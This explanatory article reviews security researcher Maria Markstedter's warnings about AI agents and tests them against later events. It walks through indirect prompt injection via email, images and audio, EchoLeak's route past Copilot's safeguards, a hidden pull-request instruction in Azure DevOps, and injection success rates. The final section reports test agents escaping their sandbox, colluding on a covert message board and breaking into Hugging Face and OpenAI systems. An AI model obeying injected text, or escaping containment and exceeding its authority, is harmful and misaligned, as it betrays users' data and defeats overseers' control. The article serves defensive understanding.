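# Maria Markstedter on the security risks of AI agents and multimodal models

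## Who Maria Markstedter is and what the 2023 keynote argued

Maria Markstedter, known online as Azeria, is a security researcher and teacher who specialises in attacking and defending software on Arm processors, which are used in most phones and many routers, watches and cars. On 9 August 2023 she opened Black Hat USA, a large annual computer security conference in Las Vegas, with a talk on AI. She argued that businesses would soon let AI systems act on their own with access to company data, that those systems would take in pictures and sound as well as text, and that the security industry was not prepared for the combination. She returned to the subject in early 2024 at Dynatrace Perform, a conference run by a company that sells monitoring software for computer systems. Almost all of the public record of her views on AI comes from those two talks.

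### Career

Markstedter founded Azeria Labs in 2017. The company runs a free website, without advertising, that offers tutorials and practice environments to people learning to take apart Arm programs. It also sells training to technology companies and at security conferences, and its clients include law enforcement agencies. She was Chief Product Officer at Corellium, a startup that makes virtual versions of Arm devices. She sits on the boards that review talks and courses for Black Hat's European and American events, so she was something of an insider when she opened the 2023 conference. Wiley published her book *Blue Fox*, on Arm assembly language and reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions without its design documents). A companion volume about the attacker's side was still in progress when she last posted about it on Bluesky, under the name Azeria. According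 to Azeria Labs, Forbes put her on its 30 Under 30 list for technology in 2018 and named her its Person of the Year in Cybersecurity in 2020.

Markstedter brought to AI long practice in asking what an attacker can feed into a system and a settled view of how companies treat security, though none of this earlier work was in machine learning. She had set out that view in an article for Arm about internet-connected household devices. Many of these devices ship without protections that have existed for years and that a developer can often switch on with a couple of options in a build script. One of her examples was a smart home hub in which Talos, Cisco's security group, found 20 vulnerabilities in 2018. She wrote that developers work under tight budgets and deadlines, and that many companies put functionality first and treat security as an afterthought. In the keynote, she made much the same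 claim about AI companies.

### A hole in a safeguard: CVE-2023-4039

Around the time of the keynote, Markstedter and Tom Hebb, from a Meta team that tests systems by attacking them, found a gap in a safeguard that the widely used compiler GCC builds into programs. They found it during one of her courses on exploiting Arm software. The public catalogue of known vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2023-4039.

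A running function keeps its local variables in a region of memory called the stack, near saved copies of processor registers. One of these saved values is the address where the program resumes when the function ends. If the program copies more data into a variable than the variable can hold, the excess overwrites the adjacent memory at higher addresses. This is a buffer overflow, and an attacker who controls the excess data can replace the saved address and so choose what the program does next.

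A stack canary detects overflows that reach a function's saved registers. Suckevicz (2023) describes how it works in *CVE-2023-4039 gcc*, a bug report at the software company Red Hat. When the function starts, the program places a known value, the canary, between the local variables and the saved registers, and it checks that value when the function ends. An overflow that reaches the registers has to overwrite the canary first, so the check fails and the program stops.

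On 64-bit Arm, GCC's stack layout left variables whose size is set at run time outside this scheme. From low addresses to high, a function's memory held these dynamically sized variables, the saved registers, the fixed-size variables, and then the canary. An overflow from a fixed-size variable ran upwards into the canary, as intended. An overflow from a dynamically sized one reached the saved registers first, so an attacker who stopped writing before the canary would pass the check. LWN's *A GCC -fstack-protector vulnerability on arm64* (2023) adds that dynamically sized variables are arguably more likely to overflow, since they are almost always arrays.

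The repaired compiler puts every local variable below the saved registers, with the canary in between. Developers have to recompile their programs to benefit. While making the repair, Arm discovered that the new layout would make a fault in a second protection easier to trigger. Triggering it had previously required a function call with thousands of arguments, but under the new layout 64 kilobytes of local variables would have been enough. Arm's developers therefore fixed both faults together.

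The severity of the original gap is disputed. MITRE's *CVE-2023-4039* (2023) rates it 4.8 out of 10 and records the GCC project's objection that it is a missed piece of hardening, not a vulnerability by itself. Red Hat's *CVE-2023-4039* rates it zero. GCC and Red Hat have a point, because the canary helps only if a program already contains an overflow. Still, anyone who had switched the protection on had less of it than they thought, and in October 2026 the catalogue entry listed Siemens industrial controllers among the affected products.

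### The terms of the argument

In a buffer overflow, data that a program should only have stored ends up controlling what the program does. The keynote was largely about a newer way this can happen.

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans steps and carries them out with tools such as email, a browser or a database. The software developer Simon Willison defines agents more briefly as "LLMs calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (an LLM is a large language model). A multimodal model takes in more than one kind of data, such as text, images and audio. Prompt injection is an attack in which text or other input makes a model follow the attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the attacker plants the input in material that the model reads while working for someone else.

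Suppose an office worker asks an agent to summarise the morning's email, and one message tells the agent to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. If the agent obeys, the attack succeeds, even though the worker did nothing unusual and the attacker never touched the company's computers. A system's attack surface is every point where an attacker can put input in or get data out. For this agent, it includes the inbox, which anyone can write to. A threat model is a structured account of what needs protecting, who might attack it and how. Here it would list the invoices, anyone who knows the worker's address, and the body of an email. Before agents, few companies would have thought that the text of an email could give software instructions.

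### How good the record is

Black Hat posted an hour-long recording of the keynote on YouTube, listed in Class Central's *Guardians of the AI Era*. The quotations that follow are taken from reporters' accounts, which do not always agree, and were not transcribed from the recording.

The fullest account is Crouse's (2023) *Black Hat 2023 Keynote*, written for TechRepublic from a transcript of a colleague's recording, but it contains some errors. A photo caption dates the talk to 10 August, but Black Hat (2023) had announced it for 9 a.m. on Wednesday 9 August, and Channel Futures' *Black Hat USA* also places it on the Wednesday. Crouse describes researchers hiding instructions in "a picture of an audio file", which must mean a picture or an audio file. She also quotes Markstedter as predicting that "data infiltration" would become trivial because agents have access to everything, but the context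 seems to call for "exfiltration", the theft of data. Crouse writes "identity and asset management", while both Channel Futures and SC Media's *Black Hat USA keynote* have "identity access management", a standard industry term and almost certainly what Markstedter said.

BizTech's *Black Hat USA 2023* (2023) opens with an editor's note saying that an earlier version misquoted Markstedter, so only the corrected text is usable. The weakest account is Smith's *Bracing for the AI-Driven Cybersecurity Landscape of Tomorrow* (2023), published on the developers' site DZone. Smith credits one warning to a "Sergienko" whom the article never introduces, and ends with nine recommendations for developers without saying whose they are. They may well be Smith's own, so they are not a reliable source for Markstedter's views.

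None of these reporters put her claims to a critic, so the claims went into print largely unchallenged. Channel Futures belonged to the same parent company as Black Hat, and the security firm Barracuda Networks paid for the TechRepublic reporter's flight and hotel. These ties matter little for establishing what she said, since the accounts agree on the substance.

### The keynote, step by step

The talk was titled "Guardians of the AI Era: Navigating the Cybersecurity Landscape of Tomorrow". Jeff Moss, the founder of Black Hat, spoke in the same session. Moss, not Markstedter, made the remarks about turning every problem into a prediction problem and about governments regulating early for once. Reporters rearrange talks, so the order of the steps below is reconstructed from several accounts.

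She began by describing how the release of ChatGPT gave nearly everyone access to tools that had been limited to a small minority, and how large companies then started competing for the new market. She thought Microsoft was ahead. It had reportedly put $13 billion into OpenAI and was hurrying to build ChatGPT into all its products. She said corporations race like this whenever a new type of technology arrives, and that such races "are not driven by a concern for safety and security", because security slows them down.

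An investment figure shows that companies were racing, but not that they neglected security. For that, according to the reports, Markstedter relied on precedent, chiefly the first iPhone. In BizTech's corrected text, she also says that no vendor wants to look easy to hack, since vendors have revenue to protect and users to win, so she was not claiming that companies are indifferent to security. Together, her remarks imply that competition eventually leads companies to improve security, but only after the product has shipped and people have begun to break it.

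Markstedter then said that a model of that time was "more like a troubled teenager" because it lied, made things up and was completely unpredictable, yet people trusted it anyway. She joked that it was luckily in the safe hands of big technology companies racing one another for market share, which got a big laugh, according to Channel Futures. SC Media reported the comparison as a warning that models need supervision, though the word "supervision" is outside the quotation marks and may be the reporter's gloss. The rest of her argument depends on the models' unpredictability, because software that acts erratically inside a company's accounts can do more harm than a chatbot that gives erratic answers.

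Some companies soon banned employees from using ChatGPT. Markstedter explained that OpenAI was a black box to them and that, by default, whatever staff typed in would become part of OpenAI's data. She argued that businesses still wanted AI despite the bans, but objected to losing control of their data. This created a market for machine learning as a service, on platforms such as Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, where a company can build a model into its own products and deploy it within its own infrastructure.

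The turning point of the talk is the move to models hosted under the company's own control, which the reports pass over rather quickly. Self-hosting addresses the worry behind the bans, that secrets would leak to an outside provider, but it also brings the model much closer to those secrets. Smith notes that in-house platforms lead to assistants with broad access to internal systems.

Most models in use handled one kind of input at a time, but Markstedter then turned to multimodal models, an idea that she said had been around for two years and was starting to take off. The more sources a system draws on, the greater the chance that an attacker can corrupt one of them, and she cited a paper from the previous month on hiding instructions in images and sounds. Crouse confuses two separate issues by explaining that multimodal models are a problem because more autonomous systems can take more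 risks. A model that reads pictures gives an attacker more ways in, whether or not it can act afterwards, while autonomy determines how much damage a successful attack can do.

The talk led up to autonomous agents. Markstedter said that businesses really want "a super-smart workforce" that works at all hours without a salary. In August 2023 this was mostly a forecast. She spoke of people "fumbling around" with experimental agents. One example was ACT-1, a model that the company Adept was still developing to operate a web browser and any other software on a computer. Such an agent might download malicious code while trying to solve a security problem. It would work partly from a company's own curated data and partly from the public internet. Its actions would be non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different results, so nobody can list its behaviour in advance. She asked,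 "How do we know if these outcomes can be trusted?"

Markstedter addressed the objection that a person could stay in charge of every step. She said one could argue that agents should and will stay subservient to humans, but that their usefulness depends on their being autonomous. Much of her case rests on this claim, which is a judgement about economics more than about technology. A company could accept a slower and less useful agent in exchange for a safer one, but she bet that most would not, because of the competitive race her argument started from.

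Markstedter ended by telling the audience that security people could either show that autonomous agents with access to everything are far too risky, or accept that such agents are coming and work out how to make them safe, which would mean rethinking access management and data security. She said that anyone not already thinking about the risks of models inside their own company was "doing it wrong", and she expected current threat models to change radically within a few years.

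### The 2024 talk, and after

Markstedter spoke at Dynatrace's Perform conference in Las Vegas, which SiliconANGLE (2024) was covering on 1 February. According to TechRadar's *The security implications of AI integration*, she told the audience that companies adopting AI were doing too little about the shortage of skills and resources for securing it. She argued that security teams and data scientists needed to talk to each other more to deal with the risks of AI agents and "composite AI". She drew on her own frustration with scarce resources when she was reverse engineering Arm processors.

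The emphasis had moved from what might go wrong to who would be able to handle it. The setting matters, though, because a talk about the unmet need to secure AI suited its host, Dynatrace, which launched a product at the same conference for monitoring how a customer's AI systems behave. Dynatrace's *Mitigating risk with AI observability* describes the launch and uses "composite" for the company's own mix of predictive, causal and generative AI. The host's interest doesn't make the talk wrong, and Markstedter had said much the same in her Black Hat talk, which featured no such product.

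A limited search found no later statement by her on AI. Her Bluesky posts into early 2025 are about Arm, her books, her training courses and a work visa, except for one in which she asked whether anyone knew someone who worked on AI safety research. That post's place in the feed suggests that she wrote it in 2023, before the keynote.

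## Instructions hidden in images, audio and email

Markstedter discussed phishing in her keynote. Companies have spent years teaching staff not to click on links or open attachments in suspicious emails. An agent that handles the inbox opens the attachments itself, before a trained employee can judge whether the email is suspicious. Crouse quotes Markstedter as saying "we now have to worry about the AI agent being exploited" in this way. She compared an agent to "another person who believes anything they read on the internet" and who, "even worse, does anything the internet tells it to do".

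In her 2024 talk, Markstedter repeated that more sources give an attacker more ways in. She said that agents would have to draw on outside data, some of which would be malicious but look harmless to a security evaluator. According to TechRadar, she said that with multimodal models the instructions no longer have to be in the text of a website or email, because "they can be hidden in images and audio files". By late 2026, evidence from commercial products supported her warning about email much more strongly than her warning about images and audio.

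### Why a model follows a stranger's instructions

A language model works on one long sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. When an office worker asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email, the software around the model combines the developer's instructions, the worker's request and the emails into one sequence, and the model predicts what should come next. The software can add labels showing where each email begins and ends, but the labels are only more tokens. The model has learned to give them some weight, but nothing forces it to. Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak* that models treat everything in the prompt as a potential instruction.

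The attacker's email can enter the prompt even if the worker never asks about it. Many workplace assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches the company's files and messages for anything relevant to a question and pastes the results into the prompt. Those results include the attacker's email if it looks relevant.

Older software had a similar problem called SQL injection, where an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for a surname, and a poorly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the surname to the database separately, so that the database never treats the surname as a command. Reddy and Gujral point out that prompts allow no equally strict check, because natural language has no fixed format. A request to send over some invoices may be text the assistant should summarise or an order it should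 carry out, depending on who wrote it.

Adir Gruss, chief technology officer of the startup Aim Security, calls this mixing of trusted and untrusted material the basic design flaw of agents. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), he makes a comparison very close to Markstedter's: "Imagine a person that does everything he reads".

### The 2023 paper on images and sounds

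A multimodal model converts a picture into the same kind of numbers it uses for words and puts those numbers in the same sequence as the user's request. In simplified notation, its output is D(E(text) ‖ V(image)), where E and V convert the text and the image into numbers, ‖ joins the results end to end, and D produces the answer.

Small changes to many pixels can greatly alter what a model computes from an image, while a person still sees more or less the same picture. An attacker who can calculate how each pixel affects the model's answer can keep adjusting them until the model gives the desired answer. The same method works on sound recordings.

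The paper that Markstedter cited in the keynote, *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023), applied this method to chatbots. The researchers tested two small open-source models, LLaVA-7B with images and PandaGPT-7B with both images and audio. They first tried adding the instruction to the picture as visible text or to the recording as speech. This did not work on either model, but altering the pixels or the sound did.

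The researchers demonstrated two kinds of attack. In a targeted-output attack, the model answers a question about the file with text the attacker chose. One altered audio clip made PandaGPT produce a phishing message. Dialog poisoning works because a chatbot processes the whole conversation again before each reply. The altered file makes the model state the attacker's instruction in its first answer, and the model keeps following that instruction in later replies. One picture made LLaVA talk like a pirate, and an audio clip made PandaGPT mention Italy in its answers. The models could still discuss the content of the picture or recording.

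The evidence is thin. The attacker needed white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model's internal parameters. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this realistic because companies release strong models openly and the code of closed ones may leak. That is fair for a business running an open model, but much less so for one using a closed commercial service. The paper shows a handful of sample conversations and gives no success rate. The researchers also did not limit how much they changed each file or try to make the attack stealthy. In dialog poisoning, the victim can read the instruction in the chatbot's first reply.

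The victim in the paper is a person who receives a picture or clip, gives it to a chatbot and asks about it. The paper also has no agent, so the one Markstedter described, which opens attachments by itself, was her own extrapolation. It was reasonable, since with such an agent the attacker wouldn't need to get a person to give the file to a chatbot.

Crouse's description of the paper is misleading. She writes that the altered file injects malicious instructions into code that an AI might then access, but the attack involves no such code. The instruction is in the pixels or the sound, and it affects what the model writes. She also says that the files look and sound harmless to people, which overstates the paper's claim. In several cases, the change affected an unimportant part of the picture and looked like an image-processing fault.

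Researchers have since taken up the technique. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) describes an attack that extracts documents from systems that search pictures as well as text. The attack uses an image to deliver the instruction, a step the paper does not present as new. It also notes that the usual defences, such as classifiers that look for instructions, examine text but not the pixels of an accompanying image. This supports Markstedter's point about extra routes, since a company that screens the text of an email may not screen its images. Still, these are researchers' demonstrations, and the flaw in a commercial product that came closest to her warning needed only plain text.

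### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. In January 2025 Aim Security found that an outsider could make it leak a company's data by sending an employee one email. Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft and made it public on 11 June 2025 under the name EchoLeak. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability catalogue, rates it critical, at 9.3 out of 10.

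The attacker's email looks like normal business correspondence. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question, and the software pulls the email into the prompt along with internal files. The email's instructions lead Copilot to include an image in its answer and to write confidential information into the image's web address. When the employee's device tries to load the image, it sends the information to the attacker.

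The attack got past three of Microsoft's safeguards. A classifier was supposed to catch injected instructions, but the email was worded as though it was addressed to a human. A filter was supposed to remove outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed one way of writing them. The third safeguard let images load only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch material from elsewhere. The email also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

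Aim described EchoLeak as the first "zero-click" attack on an AI agent. The employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. Goldman writes that Copilot scans a user's email in the background, but in Reddy and Gujral's more detailed account, nothing happens until the employee asks Copilot something.

Aim Security's *EchoLeak* explains that the attack could have exposed anything in Copilot's context, including the entire chat history and any files Copilot had fetched. Aim thought companies using the default settings had very likely been at risk. Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the flaw before any customers were affected, and Aim also says that none were. Aim's agreement is some evidence for this, because it sells protection against such attacks and would have gained from reporting that customers were harmed. The fix took about five months, which Gruss thought was slow.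 Microsoft tried one in April but found further problems in May.

The discoverers and outside observers disagree about how new EchoLeak was. Aim's full report, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), presents it as a new technique, "LLM Scope Violation", that may also work on other chatbots and agents. Reddy and Gujral say people had largely thought of such attacks as theoretical until then. Willison (2025), in a blog post, calls it an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. He expects the same problem wherever a system combines private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Willison's account is more convincing, since the basic trick was familiar and Aim added a way to do it without a click, past several defences, in a very widely used product.

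EchoLeak matches the central point of Markstedter's 2023 warning. A malicious email reached the AI directly, and anti-phishing training would not have helped because the attack did not rely on deceiving the employee. Copilot could also read whatever the employee could read, much as she had predicted in describing agents with access to "all of our data and apps".

Other parts of her warning fit the attack less well. The instructions were ordinary text in the body of the email, not in an attachment, and an image was used only to get the data out. Copilot was also much less autonomous than the agents she had in mind. It was answering a question and could not send emails on its own, which suggests that she overestimated how much autonomy an attack would need. She had also predicted that stealing data would become "rather trivial", but Gruss's team spent about three months reverse engineering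 Copilot before they could do it with a single email.

Similar flaws have since been found in Copilot. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) describes one from March 2026 in nearly the same words as the EchoLeak entry, rates its severity 7.1 and lists it as fixed and not exploited. Unlike EchoLeak, it required some action by the user. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) describes another command-injection flaw, disclosed in June, that could leak data.

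### Attack success rates in 2026

Some AI companies now measure how often such attacks work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, gives unusually detailed figures. Anthropic released a successor in November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the figures below are as of September.

The added safeguards in the table are probes that inspect incoming material for injected instructions. The browser test also used a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

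| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attacker | Success without added safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of 37 scenarios | Fixed set of 1,804 attacks from public competitions | 0.1% after one try, 1.0% after 15 | Not reported |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Automated, trained on the same scenarios, 200 tries at each | 9.26% of tries | 2.05% of tries |
| Coding, same 40 scenarios | Stronger version of the same attacker | 56.87% of tries | 12.80% of tries |
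| Operating a computer, 14 scenarios | Automated, 200 tries at each | 0.07% of tries | 0.07% of tries |
| Using a browser, 110 scenarios | Attacks developed against an older model, 10 tries at each | 2.64% of tries | 0% of tries |

On the fixed benchmark, which the security firm Gray Swan runs, attacks on the best model from another company succeeded 9.2% of the time after 15 tries. For most of the other companies' models, the rate was between 24% and 53%.

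All the successful attacks behind the 56.87% figure went through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers when a request triggers Fable 5.1's filter against misuse for hacking. In the test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests, and the figures imply that attacks succeeded on nearly nine in ten of those. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The filter meant to prevent misuse thus exposed users to a different risk. The result somewhat overstates Fable 5.1's resistance, though, because the filter may have diverted the most dangerous requests to the older model.

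Anthropic considers the coding tests harsher than real life, because real attackers don't know exactly how their target's system is set up and repeated attempts make detection more likely. EchoLeak makes this less reassuring, since it shows that an attacker can take time to study a commercial product, as Aim did. Anthropic also points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes.

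The system card's section on prompt injection does not report separate results for instructions hidden in pixels or audio, so it provides no direct test of Markstedter's warning about doctored images and sound files. The browser test partly covers hidden instructions in images, because it includes attacks that the model sees in screenshots.

### Whether training can remove the flaw

Attack success rates have fallen quickly in some settings. VentureBeat, citing the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reported that when the model operated a computer through its screen, an attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first try and 78.6% of the time within 200 tries. In September, with 200 tries at each scenario, attackers beat Fable 5.1 at least once in 2 of 14 scenarios, or about 14%. The difference is large, though the attackers may not have been identical.

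The most optimistic assessment was of Claude Opus 5, which came out between those two models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios, and contrasted this with OpenAI's admission the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Later tests of Opus 5 gave worse results. In Anthropic's September browser test, 2.09% of attack attempts succeeded without added safeguards, and none succeeded with them. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% in The Decoder's report and 4.8% in September, when Anthropic's results covered more scenarios and attacks. In the coding test, the original automated attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.68% of attempts, and a stronger one succeeded in 90.93%. The model was the same in both coding tests. The main change was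 that Gray Swan had trained the stronger attacker for longer and on a more varied set of attacks.

The main reason a low success rate doesn't prove that training has solved prompt injection is that, as Anthropic warns, a model can do well against known attacks and still fall to new ones. Even a perfect score would leave some doubt. The browser test with safeguards involved 1,100 tries, and by a standard statistical rule of thumb, zero successful attacks in 1,100 independent tries is compatible with a true success rate of almost 0.3%. That estimate covers only attacks like the ones in the test.

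The flaw may not be permanent. Gruss thinks a lasting fix requires a redesign, possibly of the models themselves, that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data more clearly. Reddy and Gujral suggest marking outside text and telling the model never to follow instructions in it. That should help, but it still depends on training the model to act on the marking. For now, the evidence fits OpenAI's position better than the claim of a solution, because training has made attacks much rarer in several settings but nobody has shown that it can rule them out.

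Markstedter seems to have expected something like this, but the record of what she said is weak. Crouse calls model alignment "one possible solution", describing it as instructing an AI to avoid actions that conflict with its intended objectives, and adds that some attacks target alignment itself. Crouse doesn't put either statement in quotation marks, so the wording may be hers rather than Markstedter's.

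The remark also conflates two problems that Bagdasaryan and colleagues distinguish. Attacks on alignment are usually jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and wants the model to do something forbidden. In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim, and the action may be ordinary. For example, forwarding invoices is theft if a stranger requested it instead of the worker. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore does little to prevent indirect prompt injection unless the model also learns whose requests to follow.

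Models have become much better at resisting hidden instructions since 2023. Agents no longer do everything the internet tells them to, at least when they run on the best models. But the view that alignment is only a partial answer, which either Markstedter or Crouse expressed, has held up well. Even with the probes on, the stronger coding attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

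## AI agents with access to company systems

How much harm a hidden instruction can do depends on what the agent that obeys it can reach. Markstedter came to this at the end of the keynote and returned to it in 2024. Her argument has five steps:

1. Companies want agents because agents can work on their own.
2. A useful agent needs both the company's internal data and information from the open internet.
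3. An agent's actions are non-deterministic, so nobody can list them in advance.
4. Companies wrote their access rules for people and for predictable programs.
5. Companies therefore have to rethink those rules.

Press reports attribute all of this to her except the fourth step, which the conclusion needs. The rules are part of identity and access management, the rules and software that control who or what may use which data and applications. An administrator can give a payroll program access to only the salary records, because the program does the same job every month. An employee gets the access that comes with their job, and the company relies on training and the threat of dismissal to prevent misuse. But an agent asked to sort out a late delivery might need the supplier's emails, the contract or the payment system, and the administrator can't tell which until the work is under way, so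 the easy choice is to grant access to all of them.

The fourth step has support from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* explains that the common standards for logins and permissions assume predictable software, with a single known person or machine behind each request.

The third step is less precise than it looks. The administrator's main difficulty is that an agent's behaviour depends on whatever text it comes across, and nobody can test every possible text. Even a model that always gave the same answer to the same prompt could forward the invoices in response to instructions in an email. Non-determinism is not harmful in itself, since a program that picks random numbers is harmless, but it makes the administrator's problem somewhat worse because a safeguard that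 worked in testing may fail on the next run.

### What became of ACT-1

Adept, the startup behind the keynote's example, first showed ACT-1 in September 2022. The model worked through a Chrome extension. When a user typed a request, ACT-1 carried it out by clicking and typing on websites such as Salesforce, where companies keep customer records. Such an agent works inside accounts that its user has already logged in to, so the website can't easily distinguish its clicks from the user's.

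ACT-1 never became a widely used product. In June 2024 Amazon hired Adept's chief executive, David Luan, and several colleagues, and licensed the company's technology. Larger companies brought the idea to market, including OpenAI, which in January 2025 released Operator, an agent that also operates a browser for its user. By February, Operator was among the products in which Willison had seen injected instructions that could steal data.

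Markstedter's forecast held up even though her example failed. Forrester's *Identiverse 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that speakers at the identity-security conference estimated that 75–85% of organisations had started adopting agents. Vendors filled the exhibition hall, so the estimate may be too high.

### Three abilities, eight combinations

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, proposes checking any agent for the three abilities that were combined in EchoLeak: reading untrusted content, reading private data and sending data out. Anyone who can get an agent with all three to read their text can use it to steal private data.

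Take an agent in an accounts department. It may have or lack each ability, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.

| Reads untrusted content | Reads private data | Sends data out | Example | Can injected text steal data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Tidies a paragraph that the worker types in | No |
| Yes | No | No | Summarises public web pages for the worker | No |
| No | Yes | No | Searches the company's accounts | No |
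| No | No | Yes | Publishes a finished press release | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | Checks incoming emails against the accounts and shows the worker the result | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Answers the public's questions from public web pages | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Sends customers their invoices | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Reads incoming email, looks up the accounts and replies | Yes |

Only the last agent has all three abilities that data theft by injection normally requires. However, it is easy to put an agent in the wrong row. An inbox is both private data and untrusted content, so an email agent starts with two of the three abilities. An agent may be able to send data out just by loading an image, as in EchoLeak, or by showing a link for the user to click. The invoicing agent is safe only if no outsider wrote any of the files it reads. Two agents that each lack one ability may together have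 all three if they exchange messages.

If the agents can also delete files, an attacker who wants to destroy the accounts needs only an agent that reads the attacker's text. The agent doesn't have to send anything out. All four agents that read untrusted content are then open to sabotage, whereas only one was open to theft. Willison's sample of a malicious email contains instructions for an assistant to forward password-reset messages and then delete them, and only the forwarding requires all three abilities. An agent could also delete the files by mistake, without any attacker. Willison offers his test as a guard against data theft, and a company that treats it as a general safety check will miss these cases.

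The Frontier Model Forum describes one proposal to forbid any agent from having all three abilities at once. An email agent could read messages only from trusted senders, see only part of the inbox, or write only to approved addresses. The Forum concedes that such limits make agents less useful, and Markstedter made the same point about autonomy. How much usefulness is lost depends on the limit and the job. An agent that can write only to existing customers can still handle most of an accounts department's correspondence, but one that can read messages only from known senders can't help with new business.

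### A hidden instruction in a pull request

Companies use Azure DevOps, a Microsoft service, to store code and plan work on it. A developer proposes a change to the code by submitting a pull request, which includes a description of the change, and a colleague reviews it. Many reviewers now ask an AI coding agent to help. The agent accesses Azure DevOps through a Microsoft connector built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to tools. It works with the reviewer's permissions.

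*Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that researchers showed in July 2026 how an attacker with access to one project could hide an instruction in a pull request's description. The web page doesn't show the instruction to human readers, but the connector passes it to the agent. In the demonstration, when a reviewer asked the agent to look at the change, the agent copied confidential text from the wiki of another project, which the attacker had no right to access, and posted it on the attacker's pull request.

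The agent had all three of Willison's abilities, and it could leak the data without sending it outside Azure DevOps, by posting it in a comment on a page the attacker could read. Nobody stole a password or broke a permission check. The researchers call this a case of the "confused deputy", an old security term for a trusted program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority.

Microsoft acknowledged the report and assessed how urgent the problem was. Underhill mentions no completed fix. Microsoft's connector already used spotlighting, a partial defence that marks outside text as untrusted, but only for wiki pages and build pipelines, not for pull request descriptions.

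This was a demonstration, and Underhill reports no victims. It is still the clearest support for Markstedter's view of access, because the secret leaked even though every permission worked as designed. It also suggests a fairly conventional remedy, which is to limit an agent's access to the project whose code it is reviewing. The agent seldom needs to read another project's wiki, and it could not have carried out the theft without that access.

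### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a large website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models, which it had been testing, had carried out the break-in.

In the test, ExploitGym, models try to find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to measure its models' maximum capabilities, and cut the test environment off from the internet except for a service that supplied software packages. OpenAI (2026) first described models so fixed on solving the test that they broke out of the test environment and looked for the answers in Hugging Face's database.

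OpenAI's longer account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), is less flattering to the company. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began leaving one another messages during training in May, and some reached the internet that month. An internal team saw signs of both in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff on call traced it to the agents' message board but decided the evaluation could continue. After an outage in early July, a security team rebuilt the package service, which wiped the message board, and testing resumed. The managers handling the outage didn't know what the message board meant.

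By 8 July the agents had restored the message board and their internet access. They entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and spread through them over a weekend. They also went back into OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI noticed on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the breach.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. It revoked the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and reported the incident to the police. OpenAI's agents also got into accounts on other services, and some copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI restricted access to the model mainly responsible and paused part of its training of new models. Its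 largest planned run was still on hold in late August. The agents gained nothing from the break-in. Most already had the answer they needed but continued on the mistaken assumption that the scoring required more.

This resembles Markstedter's example of an agent that downloads malicious code while trying to solve a security problem. In both cases, the agent does damage while pursuing a task its owner set. No outsider directed any of this, so it differs from the prompt injection she described. Her question about whether anyone can trust the outcome of an agent's work applies directly.

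One episode also resembles her remark about a person who believes anything they read. An agent had stopped before running code on Hugging Face's systems, reasoning that its instructions didn't cover this. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. OpenAI acknowledges that its agents didn't consistently distrust goals from other agents, though some refused to take part.

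Her argument about access fits the incident less well. She was concerned with how much access companies would give their agents, but OpenAI had given these agents very little. They gained the rest by exploiting previously unknown flaws. Limiting an agent to one service works only if the agent cannot break the software that enforces the limit, and as far as the reports show, Markstedter was not predicting in 2023 that agents would be able to do that.

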